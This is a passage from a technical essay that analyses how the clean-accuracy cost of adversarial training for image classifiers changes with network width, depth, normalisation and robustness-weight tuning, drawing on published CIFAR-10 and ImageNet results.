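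Suppose that accuracy rises with some underlying ability, but with diminishing returns. Loftus found that only one pattern then remains ambiguous, the one in which the lines converge toward higher accuracy. The clean accuracies show this pattern, so diminishing returns alone could turn a constant loss of ability into a loss of accuracy that shrinks with width. For the clean–robust gap, the lines move apart as accuracy rises, so the gap would still grow on any scale of this kind. It also grows in log-odds, from 1.60 to 2.10. The growth of the gap is therefore a more reliable finding than the shrinking loss of clean accuracy, although the gap is the worse measure of the cost of robustness.

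### Choosing a scale by the question

Loftus's warning applies to people who use accuracy to measure something else, as psychologists do when they use recall rates to study memory. People who run image classifiers often care about the mistakes themselves, and for that purpose the observed rates are enough. In *Discourse on measurement*, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) discuss a memory experiment like the one Loftus imagined. They accept that recall rates fell faster in one condition, but not that memory strength did. By the same reasoning, it is true that the wide network loses 7.9 points and the narrow one 13.3, but the claim that robustness is easier for wide networks needs an argument for using a particular scale.

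| Question | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| How many more mistakes per 1,000 unaltered images will the robust network make? | 133 | 79 |
| How many times as many mistakes will it make? | 2.82 | 2.65 |
| How many images will it handle per mistake, compared with the standard network? | 4.9 instead of 13.7 | 7.9 instead of 20.8 |

The first question matters to an operator who pays a fixed price for each mistake. Over a million images, robustness adds 133,000 mistakes with the narrow network and 79,000 with the wide one. The operator saves the same amount whether that reduction comes from a lower ratio or from a better standard network.

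Epidemiologists face the same choice. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which, compared with non-smokers not exposed to asbestos, the risk was 21.7 times as high for unexposed current smokers, 10.2 times for exposed non-smokers, and 43.1 times for exposed smokers. The last figure would be about 221 if the two risks multiplied and 30.9 if they added. So the factors interact strongly on a multiplicative scale, but the data are consistent with no interaction on an additive scale. The investigators wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. The additive scale suits that question because it measures extra cases, and on that scale they found no reason for a special programme.

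The error ratio suits the question of whether adversarial training multiplies a network's error rate by the same factor at every size. The choice of measure also affects extrapolation. Suppose a future standard network has a 1% error rate. The robust version would have an error rate of 8.9% if the wide network's accuracy loss of 7.9 points carried over, 2.6% if its error ratio did, and 2.8% if its log-odds gap did. We can't tell from two widths which of these quantities stays constant, if any does.

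A constant error ratio can't hold everywhere, though. At a ratio of 2.82, a standard network with an error rate above about 35% would need a robust counterpart with an error rate above 100%. A constant log-odds gap never implies an impossible accuracy, which is a reason to prefer it when fitting a curve across very weak and very strong models. Pharmacologists face a similar problem when they test whether two drugs reinforce each other, because the share of cells that survive also lies between 0 and 1. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for such data, and advises reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. The drawback of log-odds is that few operators would ask a question in those units.

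### What the experiment supports about capacity

Mądry and colleagues mainly claim that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. They argue that a simple boundary may be enough to separate the training images of two classes, but a robust classifier has to keep the whole neighbourhood of each image on the correct side, which can require a much more complicated boundary. They don't claim that the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training shrinks as networks grow.

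None of the cost measures above tests that claim directly. The best evidence for it is the training loss, which Mądry and colleagues report for the images each network trained on. With standard training, the loss was 0.00357 for the narrow network and 0.00371 for the wide one. With PGD training, it was 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.0218 for the wide one, a fifty-fold drop. The narrow network had enough capacity to fit the clean images but not the attacked ones.

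The wide network classified attacked training images much more accurately than attacked test images. A misclassified image adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the total loss, because the correct label then has a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.0218 therefore means that the network got at most about 3% of the attacked training images wrong, but it misclassified half of the test images attacked with seven-step PGD. Widening the network raised robust accuracy under the stronger test attack by only 2.1 points, so the extra capacity mostly improved the fit to the training set. Mądry and colleagues expected higher-capacity networks to improve on these results, but capacity may no longer be the main limit for a network that already fits its attacked training images this well.

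They make one observation about clean cost, which is that small networks have to sacrifice performance on natural images to gain any robustness at all. The evidence is mostly from MNIST, where they started with a tiny network (2 filters in one layer, 4 in the next and 64 hidden units) and kept doubling its size. Under PGD training at ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1, small networks learned nothing and gave every image the same label, losing nearly all of the clean accuracy they could reach with standard training. At sixteen times the starting width, clean accuracy was 99.2% with standard training and 98.8% with PGD training, a clean cost of 0.4 points and an error ratio of 1.5.

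The cost falls steeply from the smallest of these networks to the largest, whether measured in points, as an error ratio or in log-odds. The CIFAR-10 networks differ because the narrow one is far from collapse, reaching 79.4% accuracy. The cost still falls from the narrow network to the wide one, clearly in points but only slightly as an error ratio.

Widening the network doesn't restore the clean accuracy lost to PGD training, either. The wide PGD-trained network makes 1.74 times as many mistakes on clean images as the narrow standard network, which has about a hundredth as many weights.

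## ImageNet networks from 152 to 638 layers

The wide CIFAR-10 network made a third fewer mistakes than the narrow one even with standard training, which is a large part of why the answer there depends on the measurement scale. Very deep ImageNet networks mostly avoid this complication, because adding layers to a 152-layer network hardly improves it under standard training. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training*, trained residual networks (ResNets) of five depths on adversarial images, and both clean and robust accuracy kept rising up to 638 layers.

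The perturbation limit was ε = 16/255, twice that of the CIFAR-10 experiments. For each training image, the attacker picked one of the 1,000 classes at random and took 30 PGD steps of 1/255 towards it, starting from the clean image 20% of the time and from a random point within the limit otherwise. The training batches contained no clean images. In testing, the attacker again aimed at a random class but took 2,000 steps (PGD-2000). A random class is often nothing like the true one, so reaching it is harder than causing any wrong answer, and the robust accuracies are probably higher than they would be if any wrong answer counted.

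The training code came from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), in which Xie, Wu and colleagues estimated that 30-step adversarial training takes about 30 times the computation of standard training. Their 152-layer network took about 52 hours to train on 128 GPUs.

The first two columns of accuracies below are from Xie and Yuille's results, and the other two are arithmetic on them.

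| Layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-2000) | Clean–robust gap (points) | Robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% | 19.9 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% | 19.7 | 0.69 |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% | 20.8 | 0.68 |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% | 20.5 | 0.69 |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% | 20.5 | 0.69 |

In their text, Xie and Yuille report 68.7% clean accuracy for the deepest network, 6.1 points above the 152-layer one, but their table gives 67.2% and a difference of 5.1 points. The text's figures imply 62.6% for the 152-layer network, which also differs from the table. The table is the safer source because it lists each network's accuracy under five attack lengths, and those figures rise steadily with depth.

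Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by less as networks get deeper. The gap between clean and robust accuracy doesn't reflect this change, because it stays near 20 points throughout. With standard training, accuracy was 78.9% at 152 layers and 0.5 points higher at 338.

| Measure | 152 layers | 338 layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cost (points) | 16.8 | 14.0 | −17% |
| Share of accuracy lost | 21.3% | 17.6% | −17% |
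| Error ratio | 1.80 | 1.68 | −6% |
| Log-odds gap | 0.83 | 0.71 | −14% |

The cost also falls when measured in images per mistake, the scale on which the wide CIFAR-10 network lost more than the narrow one. The two scales agree here because the standard error rate barely changed, from 21.1% to 20.6%. If the error ratio had stayed at 1.80, the clean cost at 338 layers would have been 16.4 points, so improvement in the standard network accounts for only 0.4 points of the 2.8-point fall, whereas on CIFAR-10 it accounted for most of the fall.

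Sampling noise can't explain the change. Even if the errors in the four accuracies are independent, the fall in points is about seven standard errors, and the fall in the logarithm of the error ratio is about four and a half. Differences between training runs also look small, at least for standard training. Xie and colleagues trained the standard 152-layer network three times and got 78.91%, 78.96% and 78.87%. There is only one robust network at each depth, but clean accuracy rises at all four steps, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

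Xie and Yuille describe standard accuracy as saturated beyond 200 layers. If it is still 79.4% at 638 layers, the robust network there is 12.2 points less accurate on clean images, and the error ratio is 1.59. The robust networks' gains in clean accuracy slowed with depth, from 3.5 points per doubling between 152 and 200 layers to 2.5, 2.1 and 1.7 over the later steps. At 1.7 points per doubling, reaching 79.4% would take another seven doublings, to about 80,000 layers.

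The paper's explanation is that a 152-layer network still underfits adversarial images, which have a more complicated distribution than clean ones. Mądry and colleagues made a similar argument about capacity.

### The same 152 layers with a different mix of images

Xie and Yuille used the same training recipe for all five networks in the depth comparison. They also trained 152-layer networks with other recipes, mainly to find out what makes a network robust. These experiments give a sense of how much the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training depends on choices other than size.

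ResNets normally contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using their mean and variance. During training, a layer computes these over the current batch of images and collects running averages, which it uses after training. In the depth comparison, Xie and Yuille switched to the running averages for the last ten epochs (passes through the training set). At 152 layers, the switch raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2% and lowered clean accuracy only from 62.3% to 62.1%. They did not use the switch for the networks in the next table.

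For these, they kept the number of adversarial images in each batch constant and varied the number of matching clean images. The drop in clean accuracy is relative to the standard network's 78.9%.

| Clean images per 100 adversarial | Clean accuracy | Clean cost (points) | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Accuracy under PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.0% | 0.9 | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 80 | 77.4% | 1.5 | 56.8% | 20.3% |
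| 60 | 75.5% | 3.4 | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 40 | 73.9% | 5.0 | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20 | 68.0% | 10.9 | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| 0 | 62.3% | 16.6 | 52.5% | 39.2% |

Changing the mix of training images moves clean accuracy by 15.7 points, about three times the 5.1 points gained by going from 152 to 638 layers. It also moves the error ratio from 1.04 to 1.79 with network size held fixed. Comparing the 152-layer network in the top row with the 638-layer network trained only on adversarial images would therefore suggest that the loss of clean accuracy grows with depth, from 0.9 points to about 12.

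Robust accuracy doesn't fall smoothly as clean images are added. The networks with 60 and 80 clean images per 100 have lower clean accuracy and lower accuracy under PGD-2000 than the one with 100.

The network in the top row loses only 0.9 points of clean accuracy, but its robustness drops sharply under longer attacks. It keeps 56.2% accuracy under the ten-step PGD-10 attack, compared with 52.5% for the network that lost 16.6 points of clean accuracy and 57.2% for the 638-layer network. If the test had stopped there, the top-row network would have seemed robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Its accuracy falls to 35.6% at 100 steps, 26.6% at 500 and 20.9% at 2,000, and is evidently still falling. The network trained only on adversarial images loses just 0.4 points between 500 and 2,000 steps.

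A shorter attack in training makes this worse. When Xie and Yuille trained on the same equal mix with 10-step PGD, the network had 78.4% clean accuracy, 56.6% under PGD-10, 55.1% under PGD-20 and 3.2% under PGD-2000. The gain from depth depends much less on the number of attack steps. From 152 to 638 layers, robust accuracy rises by 4.8 points under PGD-10 and by 4.5 under PGD-2000.

### The normalisation layer

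Xie and Yuille suspected that a few clean images damage robustness so much because of batch normalisation. Clean and adversarial images produce different means and variances inside the network, so a layer that estimates one set of statistics for the mixture fits neither kind well. They tested this explanation in two ways, both with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

First, they gave the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shared all the other layers. With the clean set, clean accuracy was 79.3%, 0.4 points above the standard network's. With the adversarial set, clean accuracy was 64.4%, 14.5 points below the standard network's, and robust accuracy was 38.3%. Having both sets is of limited practical help because whoever runs the network doesn't know whether a given image has been tampered with.

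They then replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and so never mixes clean and adversarial images. Trained on the same mix of images, the network with group normalisation had 67.5% clean accuracy and 39.0% robust accuracy, compared with 78.0% and 20.9% with batch normalisation.

The group-normalised network is best compared with the batch-normalised one trained only on adversarial images, which had 62.3% clean and 39.2% robust accuracy. Robustness is the same to within 0.2 points, and clean accuracy is 5.2 points higher. Quadrupling the depth raised clean accuracy by 5.1 points, so on clean accuracy alone the change of recipe was worth as much as the 486 extra layers. (The extra layers also raised robust accuracy by 4.5 points, which the recipe did not.)

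Another result suggests that much of the lost clean accuracy is due to the normalisation layers and not the convolution filters, which extract the features. Xie and Yuille took the network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its batch normalisation layers on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, recovering about 10.7 of the 16.6 points lost. The retrained network may have lost its robustness, though, since it is much like the two-set network with its clean set switched on. Retraining a standard network's normalisation layers on adversarial images did not make it robust, and its accuracy under PGD-2000 was 0%.

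The feature-denoising paper added four blocks to the 152-layer network, each of which smooths its internal signals by averaging over similar positions in the image. With adversarial training, clean accuracy rose from 62.32% to 65.30% and accuracy under PGD-2000 rose from 39.2% to 42.6%. With standard training, the blocks made no significant difference. The gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training therefore fell from 16.6 to 13.8 points. Xie and Yuille got about the same 2.8-point reduction by adding 186 layers. Four ordinary residual blocks in the same places helped less under attack, so the extra size is not the main reason for the improvement.

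### Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy

The recipe changes the clean accuracy lost to robustness so much that it is unclear whether depth does anything a better recipe couldn't. One way to check is to compare the robustness of a 152-layer network and a deeper one with the same clean accuracy. Xie and Yuille's results contain several such pairs.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-2000) |
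|---|---|---|
| 638 layers, batch norm, adversarial images only, 30-step attack | 67.2% | 46.7% |
| 152 layers, group norm, equal mix, 30-step attack | 67.5% | 39.0% |
| 152 layers, batch norm, adversarial images only, 5-step attack | 66.9% | 37.8% |
| 152 layers, two sets of batch norm, equal mix, 20-step attack | 67.2% | 36.5% |

The deep network is between 7.7 and 10.2 points more robust than the shallow ones at about the same clean accuracy. The deeper network is also more robust in a closer comparison, where the two networks differ only in depth and in the number of attack steps used in training. A 338-layer network trained against 30 steps and a 152-layer network trained against 20 both have 65.4% clean accuracy, but the first has 44.6% robust accuracy and the second has 40.0%.

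I think this is better evidence for a benefit of size than the falling clean cost, because changing the recipe at 152 layers mostly trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, while the extra layers improve both. It isn't conclusive, because the 152-layer networks are in the table only because their clean accuracy happened to fit, and a recipe tuned for robustness at 67% clean accuracy might do better than 39.0%. Xie and Yuille also didn't train a 638-layer network with group normalisation, so we don't know whether the gains from depth and group normalisation add together.

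The 2.8-point fall in clean cost seems to understate how much depth helps. With the recipe fixed, part of the gain from depth is extra robustness, which clean cost doesn't measure. At 152 layers, shortening the training attack from 30 steps to 5 lowers robust accuracy by 4.4 points and raises clean accuracy by 4.8. If the 638-layer network could trade robustness for clean accuracy at the same rate, giving up its 4.5-point advantage in robustness would raise its clean accuracy to about 72%. Its clean cost would then be about 7 points, against 16.8 for the 152-layer network with the same robustness. This rough estimate assumes a constant exchange rate and a standard accuracy of 79.4%.

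The benefit of small increases in depth is less clear. Xie and Yuille compared depths using batches of 4,096 images, and the 200-layer network reached 63.5% clean and 43.8% robust accuracy, 1.4 and 1.6 points above the 152-layer network. With batches of 1,024, the 152-layer network reached 63.1% and 43.1%, which narrows the gaps to 0.4 and 0.7 points. The 200-layer network might also gain from a smaller batch.

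### Removing batch normalisation altogether

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, trained ResNets without normalisation layers and rescaled the weights to keep training stable. They used ε = 8/255 and a ten-step attack, and weighted clean and adversarial images equally in the loss. They trained networks of 26 and 50 layers, so the effect of size can be compared under two recipes. Their AutoAttack figures come from a fast version that runs two of its four attacks.

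| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust network's clean accuracy | Clean cost (points) | Error ratio | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 layers, batch norm | 72.68% | 52.65% | 20.0 | 1.73 | 3.78% |
| 50 layers, batch norm | 76.06% | 59.28% | 16.8 | 1.70 | 6.23% |
| 26 layers, no normalisation | 72.68% | 70.13% | 2.6 | 1.09 | 5.04% |
| 50 layers, no normalisation | 76.06% | 74.06% | 2.0 | 1.08 | 9.36% |

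At 50 layers, removing batch normalisation shrinks the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training by 14.8 points and raises robust accuracy. Going from 26 to 50 layers shrinks the drop by 3.3 points with batch normalisation and by 0.6 without it. The error ratio hardly changes with depth in either case.

The 2-point loss of accuracy is not very impressive, since the network still misclassifies more than 90% of images under attack. Wang and colleagues ran their 26-layer network with three seeds, and clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.03 points, so the effect of normalisation is not noise.

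It is less clear why Wang and colleagues' batch-normalised networks lost so much clean accuracy. Xie and Yuille's 152-layer network, also trained with batch normalisation and equal weight on clean and adversarial images, lost 0.9 points at ε = 16/255. Wang and colleagues' 50-layer network lost 16.8 points at half that limit, although a smaller limit should reduce the loss. The training attacks may account for some of the difference. Xie and Yuille's attacker aimed at a random class, while Wang and colleagues' attacker pushed each image away from its true label, towards whichever wrong class was easiest to reach.

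## Wider networks with a fixed or a retuned robustness weight

Xie and Yuille used the same training recipe at every depth, as most comparisons of model size do. But the same recipe can balance clean accuracy and robustness differently in small and large networks. Wu and colleagues looked for this effect in 34-layer wide residual networks (WideResNet-34) on CIFAR-10. They compared width 1, the basic design, with widths 5 and 10, which have five and ten times as many filters in most layers. They trained mainly with TRADES, whose robustness weight sets how heavily the loss penalises answers that change under attack, and tested with twenty-step PGD at ε = 8/255. They trained each setting three times.

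### Perturbation stability

Perturbation stability is Wu and colleagues' name for the share of images with stable answers, right or wrong. Robust accuracy counts the overlap between the correct images and the stable ones:

$$S_{\text{rob}} = S_{\text{correct}} \cap S_{\text{stable}}$$

With this identity, we can calculate the share of test images in each of four groups from only clean accuracy, robust accuracy and stability. For example, stability minus robust accuracy is the share of images that the model gets wrong with the same label before and after the attack.

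| Share of test images | Width 1, weight 6 | Width 10, weight 6 | Width 10, weight 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and stable (robust accuracy) | 47.81% | 54.18% | 56.43% |
| Correct but unstable (clean–robust gap) | 28.45% | 30.72% | 25.78% |
| Wrong but stable | 21.52% | 13.07% | 15.61% |
| Wrong and unstable | 2.22% | 2.03% | 2.18% |
| Total stable | 69.33% | 67.25% | 72.04% |

Wu and colleagues find that, with the robustness weight fixed at 6, increasing the network's width factor from 1 to 10 raises clean accuracy by 8.64 points and lowers stability by 2.08 points. Stability also falls with width at each of the other five weights they tried. They conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to attack.

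For TRADES, that conclusion is too strong. The wide network's share of images that are both correct and stable is 6.4 points higher. Its total stability is lower only because its share of images that are wrong and stable is 8.5 points lower, and stability has no benefit when the answer is wrong. Among correctly classified images, 62.7% are stable at width 1 and 63.8% at width 10, and the wide network's share is 0.6 to 1.6 points higher at all six robustness weights. The stable share of wrong answers is also probably an overestimate, because PGD normally pushes an image away from its correct label, which is unlikely to change a prediction that is already wrong.

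Under ordinary adversarial training (a weight of 1 in Wu and colleagues' general loss), stability does fall with width, from 62.1% of correctly classified images at width 1 to 58.5% at width 10. The wider network is less stable at all five weights they tested, by 2.8 to 6.2 percentage points.

### Clean accuracy with the weight fixed and retuned

At a weight of 6, the width-5 network reaches 54.45% robust accuracy and the width-10 network 54.18%. The difference is smaller than the ±0.39 that Wu and colleagues report for the width-10 runs, so the two are best treated as tied. At weights of 12 and above, width 10 is ahead by 0.4 to 1.0 points. Robust accuracy peaks at a weight of 9 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10. Zhang and colleagues had tuned the weight on a small ResNet-18 and reused it on wide networks. Raising the weight from 6 to 18 increases the width-10 network's robust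 accuracy by 2.25 points and lowers its clean accuracy by 2.69 points.

The table gives clean accuracy under several rules for choosing the weight. "Best" means the weight with the highest robust accuracy at each width.

| Training and weight | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 | Gain from 1 to 10 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 6 at every width | 76.26% | 84.44% | 84.90% | 8.64 |
| TRADES, 18 at every width | 70.13% | 79.97% | 82.21% | 12.08 |
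| TRADES, best (9, 12, 18) | 73.78% | 81.59% | 82.21% | 8.43 |
| Adversarial training, 1 at every width | 77.30% | 85.82% | 85.62% | 8.32 |
| Adversarial training, best (1.25, 1.75, 2) | 74.04% | 83.95% | 85.41% | 11.37 |

Retuning can make the gain in clean accuracy smaller or larger, depending on the training method and the fixed weight we compare it with. For the widest network under adversarial training, the best weight was the largest one tested, so the true best weight may be higher.

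To calculate how much clean accuracy is lost to robust training, we need the accuracy of standard networks, which Wu and colleagues don't report. The next table uses the 92.7% and 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues measured for their narrow and wide standard CIFAR-10 networks, which have a similar design but a different training recipe.

| Training and weight | Clean cost, width 1 (points) | Clean cost, width 10 (points) | Error ratio, width 1 | Error ratio, width 10 |
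|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 6 | 16.4 | 10.3 | 3.25 | 3.15 |
| TRADES, 18 | 22.6 | 13.0 | 4.09 | 3.71 |
| TRADES, best | 18.9 | 13.0 | 3.59 | 3.71 |
| Adversarial training, 1 | 15.4 | 9.6 | 3.11 | 3.00 |
| Adversarial training, best | 18.7 | 9.8 | 3.56 | 3.04 |

Both the accuracy gap and the log-odds gap shrink with width in every row. The accuracy gap shrinks by 5.8 to 9.6 points. But the error ratio under TRADES falls with width when the robustness weight is fixed and rises slightly when the weight is tuned for each width.

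That rise depends on the borrowed baseline. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports 94.16% clean accuracy for a ResNet widened tenfold with standard training. With that as the wide baseline, the best-weight error ratio at width 10 would be 3.05 and would fall with width too, so a one-point change in standard accuracy is enough to reverse the trend.

The best weight is also hard to pin down, because robust accuracy barely changes near its peak while clean accuracy keeps dropping. At width 5, robust accuracy varies by no more than 0.3 points for weights from 9 to 21, but clean accuracy ranges from 82.77% to 79.25%. At width 1, raising the weight from 6 to 9 adds 0.20 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 2.48 points. Wu and colleagues also tested weights of 6, 12 and 18 with other attacks. Under FAB and Square Attack, two of the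 four attacks in AutoAttack, 6 was the best of the three at width 1. With a weight of 6 for the narrow network and 18 for the wide one, the cost in points still falls, from 16.4 to 13.0, but the log-odds gap rises from 1.37 to 1.46.

The narrow network's best weight might be below 6, the lowest value tried, but PGD can overestimate robustness at lower weights. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) counted training runs in which accuracy under PGD-10 was far above accuracy under Square Attack, a sign that the PGD figure is wrong. On CIFAR-10, this happened in one of six runs at a weight of 1 and in none at 3 or 6. On CIFAR-100, it happened in all ten runs at 1, seven of ten at 3 and none at 6.

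Retuning has its clearest effect on the clean–robust gap. At a fixed weight of 6, the gap grows with width, from 28.5 to 30.0 to 30.7 points, and it also grows at every other fixed weight. At each width's best weight, the gap is nearly constant, at 25.8, 26.0 and 25.8 points. The widening gap in Mądry and colleagues' networks may therefore partly result from training both widths with the same weight.

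### Why width might reduce stability

Wu and colleagues explain the drop in stability using the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which a function changes within a neighbourhood. If the loss has local Lipschitz constant L around an image, an attacker who can move the image by at most ε can raise the loss by at most εL, so a larger L allows a larger increase.

To connect L with width they use the theory of the neural tangent kernel. It describes networks so wide that training hardly moves any weight from its random starting value, which makes their behaviour easier to analyse. For a fully connected network with H layers of width m, they bound the gradient of the loss at any point x′ within the attacker's reach:

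$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)\|_2 = O(\sqrt{mH})$$

The proof splits the trained network's gradient into the gradient at the random starting weights and the change caused by training and by moving the input. The first part is at most of order √(mH), and the second is smaller than √(mH) under the proof's assumptions. Wu and colleagues interpret the bound to mean that the Lipschitz constant grows with the square root of the width.

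The lemma gives only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. That bound rises with width, but the constant itself could stay the same or fall. The assumptions are also far from the experiments. The weights must stay within a distance R/√m of their starting values, the first and last layers aren't trained, and ε must be smaller than a small constant divided by H⁶(log m)³. For H = 34 layers, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so the lemma covers only tiny perturbations, whereas an attacker with ε = 8/255 per colour value can move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.7.

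Their measurements are better evidence than the theory. They approximated the Lipschitz constant by the largest gradient over the ten steps of the training attack, and this estimate was generally larger in wider networks throughout training. This supports the link between width and steepness for networks trained by TRADES at one weight, whether or not the theory explains it.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, dispute the square-root growth. They also use the term "perturbation stability", but for the average change in a network's output when a random change of limited size is added to the input, so a larger value means a less robust network. For one common way of setting the starting weights, their bound, up to a constant factor, is

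$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{o}}\;e^{-m/L^3} + 1$$

where L is now the number of layers, m the width and o the number of outputs. The square root makes the bound grow at small widths, and the exponential then pulls it down towards a constant. It peaks at m = L³/2, or a width of 500 for ten layers. Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers on MNIST at widths from 16 to 16,384, and the measured sensitivity rose and then fell at every depth. When the starting weights were small enough for training to change them a lot, sensitivity in two-layer networks fell with width from the start.

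This is also an upper bound, and it applies to random changes, which are much less harmful than an attacker's. The experiments used standard training, so they don't contradict the steeper gradients that Wu and colleagues measured after adversarial training. But they show that the theory gives no general reason for wider networks to be less stable.

A lower bound would be more informative, and *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves one for networks with normalisation layers. For suitable weights, the Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with depth, at a rate that doesn't depend on width. The construction pads a network of width two with extra units that have no effect on the result. The proof shows that such weights exist, but doesn't show that training finds them.

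Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Overparameterized Convolutional Residual Networks*, prove that a large enough convolutional residual network can closely match a smooth target function and have a Lipschitz constant only slightly above the function's own. They add that it is unclear how practical training would find such a network.

### Width Adjusted Regularization

Tuning the weight takes a lot of compute for wide networks. A single training run took Wu and colleagues 12 GPU-hours at width 1, 20 at width 5 and 32 at width 10, so trying six weights at width 10 took 192 GPU-hours. Their Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR) method needs less compute. Instead of the weight, it holds the ratio of the clean loss to the increase in loss under attack constant across widths.

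They first tune the weight on a very narrow network, of width 0.5, and record the ratio ζ at the end of training. This took 18 GPU-hours and gave a weight of 6 and a ratio of 30. While training a wider network, they update the weight λ after each image in a batch:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(\lambda_{t-1} + \alpha\left(\zeta - \frac{\ell_{\text{nat}}}{\ell_{\text{rob}}}\right),\,0\right)$$

where ℓ_nat is the clean loss, ℓ_rob is the increase under attack and α = 0.1. If the increase under attack is too large relative to the clean loss, the ratio falls below ζ and the weight goes up.

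| Width | Best weight by search | Robust accuracy | Weight under WAR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 48.01% | 9.12 | 48.06% |
| 5 | 12 | 55.61% | 14.37 | 55.62% |
| 10 | 18 | 56.43% | 16.43 | 56.46% |

WAR matches the search's robust accuracy at every width, and at width 10 it takes 50 GPU-hours instead of 192. Robust accuracy changes little near the best weight, so WAR doesn't need to find that weight precisely. Under AutoAttack, the width-10 network trained with WAR reaches 54.73% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the published TRADES network of the same size. Wu and colleagues don't report clean accuracies for the WAR networks, so we can't compute how much clean accuracy they lose.

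### Other experiments on width

Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' capacity experiments on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 and also found that larger networks do better. Studies that varied the width of each part of a network separately are less favourable to larger networks. Huang et al. (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, report that more parameters do not necessarily help and that shrinking the last group of layers can improve robustness.

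*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports adversarial training on CIFAR-10 of all 512 combinations of eight widths in each of three stages. Width was not substantially correlated with robust accuracy, and networks with the same FLOPs differed a lot in robustness. If every network had the same robustness weight, we would expect some of this from Wu and colleagues' results, because a fixed weight hides part of the benefit of width. But width 1 and width 10 differ by more than 6 points of robust accuracy even at a fixed weight, so how a network distributes its width probably matters too.

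### What the same settings hold equal

Training every size with the same settings keeps the attack, its limit, the number of epochs and the loss formula constant, but not the balance between the formula's two terms. At a weight of 6, the wide network has a lower clean loss and a larger penalty for unstable answers than the narrow one. In effect, it uses more of its extra capacity for clean accuracy. Comparing only the drops in clean accuracy counts that gain but ignores the robustness the wide network could have had instead.

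Networks trained for the same number of epochs may also fit their training data to different degrees. Wu and colleagues found that stability gets worse as training proceeds, and that this accounts for most of the late fall in robust accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) shows theoretically that, for very wide networks fitting a smooth function to noisy data, stopping early gives the best achievable rate of error under attack, while the error of the smoothest exact fit to the training data grows without limit. In its main experiments, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) trains every network until it classifies at least 99% of its training images correctly, so training time varies with width. As a check on MNIST, it trains every width for seven epochs. Stability increased with size in these networks, although the attack sometimes failed to find any adversarial example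 for the largest ones, which makes their figures less certain.

Equal epochs don't mean equal compute either. The width-10 network took 2.7 times as many GPU-hours per run as the width-1 network.

Networks can also be compared at equal clean accuracy instead of equal settings. Liu and colleagues tuned the TRADES weight separately for each network so that all had a clean accuracy of about 80% on CIFAR-10, then compared robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD. Their results for 34-layer networks follow.

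| Width | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.58% | 46.14% |
| 2 | 79.29% | 51.63% |
| 4 | 80.79% | 55.28% |

Robust accuracy rises by 9.1 points, and the widest network is also 2.2 points more accurate on clean images. The same pattern holds at 16, 22 and 28 layers. The standard network's clean accuracy probably improves with width by about as much as the robust network's does here, since it gains 2.5 points between widths 1 and 10 in Mądry and colleagues' figures. The gap in clean accuracy between the two would therefore stay flat or widen slightly, even though the wider network is much more robust.

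## Comparing whole trade-off curves: mixtures of standard and robust classifiers

Liu and colleagues matched their networks at about 80% clean accuracy, where the wider networks were much more robust. Someone who needs 90% clean accuracy can't tell from that comparison whether extra width would help them too, so they need the whole trade-off curve at each network size.

One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and robust accuracy and better on one of them. The trade-off curve for a model size consists of the models that no other model of that size dominates. Individual models often can't be ranked this way. In Wu and colleagues' TRADES runs at a weight of 6, the width-5 network had 84.44% clean and 54.45% robust accuracy and the width-10 network had 84.90% and 54.18%, so neither dominates.

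Drawing a curve with TRADES takes a full training run for every point. Mixing two finished networks gives a curve much more cheaply.

### Adaptive smoothing

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, take a standard classifier and a robust one, both already trained, and average their output probabilities:

$$f_i(x) = \log\left((1-\alpha)\,p^{\text{std}}_i(x) + \alpha\,p^{\text{rob}}_i(x)\right)$$

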